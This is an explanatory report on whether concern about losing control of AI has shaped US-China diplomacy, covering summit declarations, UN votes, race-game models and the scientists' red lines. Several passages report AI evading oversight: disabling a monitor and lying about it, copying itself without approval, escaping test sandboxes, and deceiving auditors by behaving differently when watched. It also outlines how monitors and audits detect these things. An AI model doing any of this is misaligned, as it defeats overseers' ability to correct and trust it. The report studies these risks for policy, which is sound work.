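# Has fear of losing control of AI changed how the United States and China deal with each other?

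## What would show that concern about loss of control had moved the two governments?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its main rival. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related computing services to China. Since 2023, though, scientists, diplomats and some company leaders have argued that the two governments should work together to guard against an AI system escaping human control, because it would threaten Americans and Chinese alike. Some cooperation has followed. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold official talks on AI. As of 4 December 2026, Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

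It is easy to establish that these things happened, but much harder to show that fear of losing control of AI caused them, because governments cooperate for many reasons and seldom give all of them.

### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, to cut computing costs, and the agent might copy itself to rented servers and keep running after engineers order it to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that loss of control on a serious scale would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of this ability but fell well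 short of the level required. In one laboratory test, researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Experts disagree widely about the danger, with some finding human extinction plausible and others expecting that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch them.

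Three other dangers are often also called loss of control. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful intent, as when a criminal gang directs a model to break into a bank and the model does what its user wants. An ordinary accident is a failure that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Military escalation can happen when a warning system falsely reports a missile launch and commanders who could have waited fire back.

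The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters here because they call for restraints on different people. The two governments can agree to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists without giving up much themselves, but to guard against loss of control they would have to restrain what their own companies and armed forces build.

Official usage is looser than this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". California law requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that people could widely act on. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said the term covers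 a "very wide spectrum". A chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards technically counts. Two governments could therefore agree to the same phrase with quite different events in mind.

### The common-threat argument

The common-threat message holds that uncontrolled AI endangers both countries equally, so that they should cooperate against it despite their rivalry. As a forecast of what governments will do, it runs like this:

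1. The danger of losing control of AI is real.
2. It would strike both countries, whichever of them built the system.
3. Neither government can prevent it alone.
4. Both governments believe all of this.
5. Therefore they will cooperate.

Singer (2026) made a recent version of this argument in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, on the eve of the Beijing summit. He wrote that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen could do catastrophic harm anywhere, and that neither government could contain the danger alone. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was writing about misuse, but the argument also applies to loss of control. This is one reason why cooperation alone is weak evidence of which danger the governments had in mind.

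Each of the four premises is open to doubt, but the bigger problem is that all four can be true and the conclusion still false. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Its leaders see a 10% chance that they will lose control of it and put human survival at risk. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, ending in either a Chinese loss of control or Chinese military supremacy, which they consider equally bad. Given these beliefs, they go ahead even though they fully understand the danger.

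*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes a simple game between two countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a cautious pace and a faster one that skimps on safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it first. If either chooses the faster pace, both bear the same expected loss from a disaster, whoever builds AGI first.

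In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and not RAND's, the country that arrives first gets 10 points and the other gets 2. A cautious country that faces a racer arrives first one time in four. Before the shared loss, a lone racer expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points and its cautious rival expects 4, while two countries at the same pace expect 6 each.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if racing costs each country 1 | Payoffs if racing costs each country 3 |
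|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One races, the other does not | racer 7, other 3 | racer 5, other 1 |
| Both race | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

In the column with a loss of 1, racing brings a country 7 points instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 5 points when they could have had 6. Both fear the accident and know it would hit them equally, but neither can prevent it alone, because one country racing is enough to bring the loss on both. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties whose separate interests lead them to a result that both dislike.

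With a loss of 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back too and only 5 by racing, so restraint has become stable. Abraham and colleagues show that racing against a rival who holds back is the better choice only when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *x* is the cautious country's chance of arriving first against a racer, *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, and *c* is the shared loss. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2, which is less than the loss of 3.

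Restraint can also become stable without greater fear, if the prize is smaller or racing gives less of a lead. If the loss stays at 1 and the winner's payoff drops from 10 to 5, the left side falls to 0.75 and restraint holds. The prize may in fact be smaller than racers suppose. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. As for the lead, if a cautious country would come first 40% of the time against a racer, the left side is 0.8, and restraint is again stable.

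*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster would have to be for the switch to occur in a similar game. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. One would therefore need to know both how likely a government thinks disaster is and how bad it thinks disaster would be compared with how good victory would be.

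Even when mutual restraint is stable, it is not assured. In the column with a loss of 3, racing remains the best reply to a rival who races, so each country has to trust the other. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At a loss of 6, that threshold falls to one-third. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse the race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less perfect the checking has to be. Some checking is still necessary, and each government also needs evidence that the other sees the danger as it does.

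One country may also be ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the leader and the laggard separate thresholds for pausing. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, its formulas make both race if they put the cost of catastrophe below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and above that each pauses regardless. If one country instead has an 88% chance of winning and both put the cost at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Two governments with the same fear can therefore behave in opposite ways, so continued racing does not show that a government is unafraid.

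A more serious limit of the models for this question is that they allow several reasons for restraint, so restraint by Washington and Beijing would not by itself show that fear of losing control was the cause. RAND's *c* combines uncontrolled AI, misuse and instability between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds misuse, misalignment (AI with goals that conflict with people's intentions) and proliferation to a race model and finds that together they could make room for cooperation. Restraint can also come from the ordinary benefits of caution. When Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, caution can hold because it gives them higher payoffs in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the shared loss stays at 1, joint caution needs to give each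 country only about 0.11 points a round more than it would get by racing alone.

### Who is talking, and whose account it is

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks are between private experts only. Participants in Track 2 talks can speak freely because what they say commits nobody. For the same reason, any agreement they reach is evidence of what experts think, and it becomes evidence of what a government thinks only once officials take it up.

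Outsiders learn about Track I meetings largely from readouts, the summaries each government publishes, and the two sides' summaries can differ. Their public remarks can differ too. After the May 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. A claim about what both governments agreed to therefore needs support from both accounts or from a joint text.

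### A scale for the record

Cooperation comes in very different weights, and a five-step scale helps to keep them apart.

| Step | What it takes | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk | Officials of both governments discuss the danger | A session on runaway AI at a summit |
| 2. Shared wording | Both governments commit to the same sentence in public | A joint statement that people must be able to shut a system down |
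| 3. A standing channel | A line or forum that works between summits | Named officials who take calls about a serious AI incident |
| 4. A verified joint practice | Both follow one procedure, and each can check the other | Common safety tests whose results both can inspect |
| 5. A costly change | A government gives up something it values, such as speed, secrecy, sales or freedom of action | A delay to a national AI project |

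Compared with the higher steps, shared wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Katzke and Futerman class a public promise as a relatively weak commitment, because a state that breaks it loses mainly its credibility. Shared wording may also record what each side wanted anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander read the 2024 nuclear statement this way. In their view, neither government's policy depended on the other's acceptance, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

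Verification is also hard because inspections open enough to prove compliance may expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. A government that accepts verification therefore usually takes on some security risk. Governments don't have to take the steps in order. Either could make a change at home that requires sacrifice without telling the other, which would be strong evidence of concern but not of cooperation.

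### Tests of cause

A high place on the scale shows that a government was serious about something. Six further tests can help determine whether that was loss of control.

Timing is the most obvious evidence and probably the weakest. It can rule out concern as the cause of a policy that came first, but a later policy may have other causes. Roussel and colleagues conclude from the sequence of expert warnings in 2023 and new government safety institutes by 2025 that the perceived cost of loss of control is "a concrete driver of state policy". The sequence doesn't establish this, because a government that worried only about cyberattacks, or wanted to write the technical standards that others would follow, could have founded the same institutes in the same years.

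Wording is better evidence, provided one checks whether a text describes AI acting outside human direction. Bessent's sentence about non-state actors describes misuse instead. A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons keeps one decision with a person, but governments could make it solely because they fear false alarms. Since 2026, the term "super intelligence" can also mislead readers, because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, including systems that are far from surpassing humans.

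A step's value as evidence also depends on who proposed it and what they stood to gain. A country that is behind in AI gains when the leader slows down, so its call for joint restraint is weaker evidence of concern than the same call from the leader. Singer writes that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese side wanted above all to get export controls lifted. If he is right, China attended the talks on AI risk partly for that reason.

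The reasons officials gave are also evidence. They deserve more weight when given to a home audience, or in an order that ministries must carry out, than in a speech to foreign guests. They deserve even more weight when they embarrass the official's own side.

The sacrifices a government makes are evidence of its motives as well as its seriousness. If a step required no sacrifice, almost any motive could explain it. The kind of sacrifice also helps identify the motive. A government afraid of misuse will limit who can obtain a model, whereas one afraid of losing control has reason to limit what its own developers train and how much they let their models do unsupervised.

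The last test is whether the policy survived a change of administration. A commitment is less likely to have been one president's gesture if a successor with different politics keeps it. The United States allows this test because Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. Xi has led China throughout, so the nearest substitute there is whether a policy lasted through a period of bad relations with Washington.

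## What have both countries signed at AI summits and the United Nations?

Since November 2023, governments have met at four international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and issued at least one declaration at each. A government that "signs" a declaration only agrees to be listed as supporting it, and none of the declarations is a treaty. The first three summits dealt only with civilian AI. Governments have addressed military AI and nuclear command in other declarations and votes.

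### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The governments wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase describes loss of control, though vaguely, as a separate risk from misuse. The governments also accepted that the harm could be catastrophic, whether deliberate or unintentional.

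They were especially concerned about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is at least as natural a worry as losing control of AI. They mentioned control only once more, when they encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to prevent misuse and "issues of control". The governments themselves resolved to study shared risks, build safety policies suited to national circumstances, support an international network of safety research and keep talking. A government could have kept all of these promises without changing how any of its companies trained a model. The text also uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

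On the second day, a smaller group issued the summit's first statement on testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with a group of AI companies. The United States is on the list, but China is not, although it had earlier helped to identify the danger. We can't tell from the list whether China refused to take part or was never invited.

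The same ten countries and the European Union met again at leaders' level in Seoul in May 2024. They issued the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science, neither of which mentions loss of control. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement with the most detailed wording on the subject in the whole summit series. All three texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They put help with chemical and biological weapons in a separate paragraph and wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", so the drafters evidently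 had two dangers in mind.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be severe without safeguards. Governments might agree, for example, that a model able to copy itself to outside servers has crossed a threshold, and its developer would then have to show that it could contain the model. In Seoul, the ministers still had only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit.

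The United States signed all three Seoul texts and China signed none. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and that China took part in the discussion of safety on the day of the ministerial statement, but it gives no reason why China did not sign. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 25 signed the ministerial statement. Besides China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign, although the European Union's signature arguably covered Ireland. The signatories were not all US allies, since they included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

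China had accepted a vaguer version of the idea in the paragraph on evading oversight six months earlier, though it might still have objected to that paragraph. Other parts of the statement look harder for Beijing to accept. The ministers recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models built on their territory, and they wanted AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test models, to work towards compatible methods. This explanation is a guess, and China's absence alone can't show what it thought about loss of control.

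The only Chinese signatory at the Seoul summit was a company, the Beijing model developer Zhipu AI. It was one of 16 AI companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government noted that the signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. The companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring their frontier models' risks and to set thresholds at which they would consider those risks unmanageable. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described these as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

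On paper, the companies' commitments came closer to a costly change than anything the governments promised, because a company that held back a model would lose sales. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments. Zhipu's signature shows that a Chinese developer could join a safety pledge alongside American rivals, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

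### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed this time and the United States, where Trump had just replaced Biden, did not. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development, and contains nothing on control, alignment or human oversight. The signatories commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul, but the one danger they specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. The statement also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. China's signature is therefore no evidence that it was concerned about losing control of AI.

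The US refusal to sign the Paris declaration is also weak evidence of indifference to losing control of AI, because the text did not mention that risk. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that neither government immediately explained its decision. A Times report reposted by Storyfa said the United States had pushed to remove wording about inclusive and sustainable AI and about "international frameworks". If so, the dispute was about regulation and social aims. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also declined to sign, although the prime minister's spokesman said it agreed with much of the declaration.

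Some people who were more worried about AI than the drafters also disliked the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

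Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit explains the American position better than the missing signature does. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as telling the leaders there, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He did warn about what foreign rivals do with AI. In the passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military strength, and he proposed blocking them.

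A year later, in New Delhi, both countries endorsed the same declaration for the first time since Bletchley. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration doesn't mention control, safety or risk. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures". Elsewhere, the endorsers mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and guidelines, nearly all of which they label voluntary.

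The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from nine days before the summit that is almost identical to the final version. Negotiators therefore didn't remove a passage on loss of control at the last minute, though they could have removed one earlier, since the draft was already a revision. The final text also refers to "respecting national sovereignty", which suited an American government that had objected to international frameworks in Paris.

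| Text | United States | China | Wording on loss of control | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | "Issues of control", distinct from misuse | Study shared risks, make national policies, support research |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | Yes | No | None | Cooperate on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Evading oversight, deception, unapproved self-copying, misalignment | Work towards shared risk thresholds |
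| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | None | Widen access, begin a UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None | Voluntary cooperation |

Bletchley is the only one of these texts that has both countries behind it and says anything about control.

### The United Nations

At the UN General Assembly, the two governments at first supported each other's resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China was among 123 other countries that co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). In July, with US support, the Assembly adopted a resolution led by China that urged rich countries to narrow the gap in access to AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* notes that neither resolution is binding, and interprets them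 as a sign that both countries wanted to shape the technology and were cooperating on the first steps.

The two resolutions show that the countries could cooperate, but mainly on development. The American text's stated purpose was to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to speed progress on the UN's development goals for 2030. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) reports that the text also called for inclusive and equitable access. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the Assembly, so both governments had a reason to back such texts even without any fear of runaway AI. American support for this language was also short-lived if the Times report about Paris is correct, because within a year the United States tried to strike the word "inclusive" from another declaration.

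In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue brings governments together to discuss it with companies and researchers. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called this a substantive step and noted that the panel's forty experts would serve in a personal capacity.

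The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so neither the United States nor China formally opposed it. The lack of US opposition is slightly informative, because the United States was willing to oppose a different resolution alone at the same meeting. It cast the only vote against a resolution on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions.

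The United States had changed course by February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against (AP, 2026). China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and said that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

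The US objections were about who gets to judge and govern AI, not whether people could lose control of it. They fit with the administration's decision in New Delhi that month to accept a text that gave nobody any authority. But the panel, which includes two Americans and two Chinese, is one of the few official bodies where scientists from both countries can assess the danger together. By voting against seating them, the US government weakened the message that the two countries face a common threat.

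The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and concern about control was again explicit. Its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, included his warning. Chinese authorities evidently did not mind readers seeing it, but Xinhua's coverage does not mean that they have adopted his view.

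The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva a few days later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the American role as working-level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. One of the four main sessions covered human oversight of AI. But in the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

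Both countries were also forming smaller groups of their own that summer. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

### Where the wording on control went

Language about loss of control grew between Bletchley and Seoul, then disappeared from the summit declarations. It moved into reports by scientists, not into the annex to the Seoul Declaration, which has none. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the panel's preliminary report describes AI agents whose capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of work that governments endorsed at Seoul, discusses loss of control at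 length.

An expert report can be blunter than a declaration because no government has to agree to it. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. That probably helps keep scientists from rival countries in the same process. It also means that the US and Chinese governments can receive the warning without having to respond to it.

The wording could have disappeared because the hosts and purpose of the meetings changed, even if both governments were still worried. Britain called its event a safety summit, whereas France, according to CSIS, wanted to present itself as Europe's AI leader, and India focused its declaration on development. The number of countries also rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. Many of the newcomers did not build frontier models and had little reason to focus a declaration on them. The UN panel found that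 the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If the two governments wanted rules on how developers control frontier models, it would have been hard to include them in a declaration that 88 other countries also had to accept.

There are some signs that expert reports bring official discussions closer together. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue saw different forums converging on AI risks, partly because of the two big reports. But the shared concerns they listed were job losses, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, not loss of control.

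### Cheap signatures or a shared vocabulary?

A sceptic can say that these signatures required too little of either government to reveal much, and the texts support this view fairly well. The two governments signed together at Bletchley, where they promised mainly to study and discuss the problem, and in New Delhi, where they promised even less. China did not sign when ministers in Seoul started work on thresholds that might one day restrict a model. Two or three summits are a small sample, and China may have had unrelated reasons for not signing. But there is no recorded case of both governments accepting a summit text that would have required either to do something difficult about loss of control.

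Signatures matter more than the sceptical view allows. If governments thought they had no consequences, they would sign everything, and neither the United States nor China has done so. The United States refused to sign a non-binding statement in Paris, then voted almost alone against the membership of a panel that cannot issue orders. Its diplomats clearly believed that statements and advisory bodies could limit their choices later. But they were guarding against regulation and UN authority, so their objections are very little evidence of how they viewed loss of control.

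Vague shared language has led to more definite work, which gives some support to the view that later talks build on it. The Seoul ministers turned Bletchley's "issues of control" into a list of behaviours that engineers can test for, and sixteen companies promised thresholds of their own. At the UN, a commitment that governments made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact led to a forty-member panel within about eighteen months. But in each case, one of the two governments was absent or opposed by the time the work became definite. China did not sign the plan for thresholds, and the United States voted against the panel's members.

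Shared wording could still help when the two governments negotiate alone. Since Bletchley, neither can easily claim never to have recognised loss of control as a danger separate from misuse, and an official who wants to raise the subject can start from an agreed phrase. If the declarations help in this way, the same distinction should appear in bilateral documents, which don't have to satisfy other countries or a host with its own agenda.

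The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the summary of the Geneva session recorded that views still differed on scope, priorities and institutions. To get loss of control onto the list of agreed priorities, the co-chairs would have to persuade the US government, which voted against the panel's membership, and many other governments that put capacity-building first.

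## What have American and Chinese scientists agreed in unofficial talks, and did governments take it up?

Scientists from both countries have signed much stronger statements about loss of control than their governments have. Most of these came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings that four computer scientists started in 2023. Two of the founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

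### Five meetings

The organisers' own record, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, covers the first four meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

| Meeting | Organisers | Asked of governments | Asked of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | The four founders, with research groups and the Ditchley Foundation | Register the most capable models, track incidents, be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system | Accept outside audits, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
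| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Register large training runs, make market access depend on international audits | Show convincingly that a system will not cross five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Agree emergency plans, fund ways to check safety claims | Prove safety to national authorities |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Set verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards | Test and monitor models before and after release |
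| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Protect infrastructure, test models for cyber and biological dangers | Delay risky releases, limit access to verified users |

The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and ended less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories warned that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to define red lines but did not yet propose any.

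In Beijing, the scientists proposed five red lines for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the statement this time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Signers from Chinese companies included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

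In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a plan for national safety authorities to meet and commit to registering models. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show those authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could require compliance for access to their markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent research on verification, which would let one country check another's safety claims.

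The Shanghai meeting was about deception. Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the other signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This was the series' most direct claim about loss of control because it concerned existing systems.

Nine months later, in London, the subject changed to the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories, who again included all four founders, asked states to recognise this as a "common threat". In the text published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

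Events probably explain much of this shift. Ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The London text is also easier for governments to accept because it is directed mainly at criminals and terrorists. But its signatories still wanted a demanding legal compact, under which governments and developers would delay the release of models that crossed a threshold.

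The five statements show that prominent scientists from rival countries can agree on a detailed text. Their views may not be typical of scientists in either country, because organisers who want a statement on extreme risks have good reason to invite people who already worry about them.

### What the five red lines forbid

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the red lines on replication, power seeking and deception concern loss of control. Help with weapons is a form of misuse, and a cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person ordered it.

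Under the line on autonomous replication or improvement, no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers building a new AI of similar or greater ability. To test for copying, researchers can put a model on an isolated computer with its own files and see whether it starts a second copy. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who later signed the Shanghai statement, and his colleagues ran such a test in 2024. They reported that a model from Meta succeeded in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the experiment measured their ability to do so, not whether they would disobey instructions.

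To detect copying outside a laboratory, inspectors would need records of the data leaving a developer's computers and a way to find copies running elsewhere. Self-improvement is harder to judge. If an engineer approves a month of automated research and the AI rewrites its own training code along the way, inspectors might disagree about whether a human had approved the change.

Power seeking means taking actions to "unduly increase" the system's power and influence. Testers could ask an AI agent to sort invoices on a network with an unprotected administrator password, then see whether the agent uses the password. After a company deploys an agent, auditors could compare the permissions it holds with those that people granted it. They would still have to decide what "unduly" means, since a trading program that performs well and receives a bigger budget every month is gaining influence with its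 owners' approval.

On weapons, the signatories said that AI should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Researchers can estimate how much a model helps by giving two groups of volunteers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. One group uses the model and the other uses only the internet. If 30% of the first group succeed and 10% of the second, someone must still judge whether the difference is substantial. By 2026, the London signatories were reporting that controlled studies had found substantial help with virology protocols, but they did not say that AI had crossed the red line. For nuclear weapons, a realistic test would require secrets that neither government would share with the other.

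An AI crosses the cyber line if it can autonomously carry out attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers can build a replica of a company's network and see whether the AI gets from the first break-in to the final damage without help. After a real attack, investigators would need the developer's logs as well as the victim's to tell whether a criminal had directed each step. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) mentions incidents in which AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether those models crossed the line would depend on how much harm they did.

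Deception, the last line, can undermine the tests for the other four. Under this line, no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the others. Testers can compare how a model behaves with and without signs that it is being watched, or train it further to bring out skills it may be hiding. They can also plant a deceptive habit in a model and ask auditors to find it. Auditors who find eight of ten planted habits learn something about how well their methods work, but a model that deceives better than the planted examples would still pass.

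Three of the lines forbid the ability to do something, which is stricter than forbidding the act. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers and suggested they meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody can yet provide such a proof for a frontier model, so a government enforcing the statement literally might have to stop its own companies from releasing their best systems. Neither government has enforced it that way.

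### Other private channels

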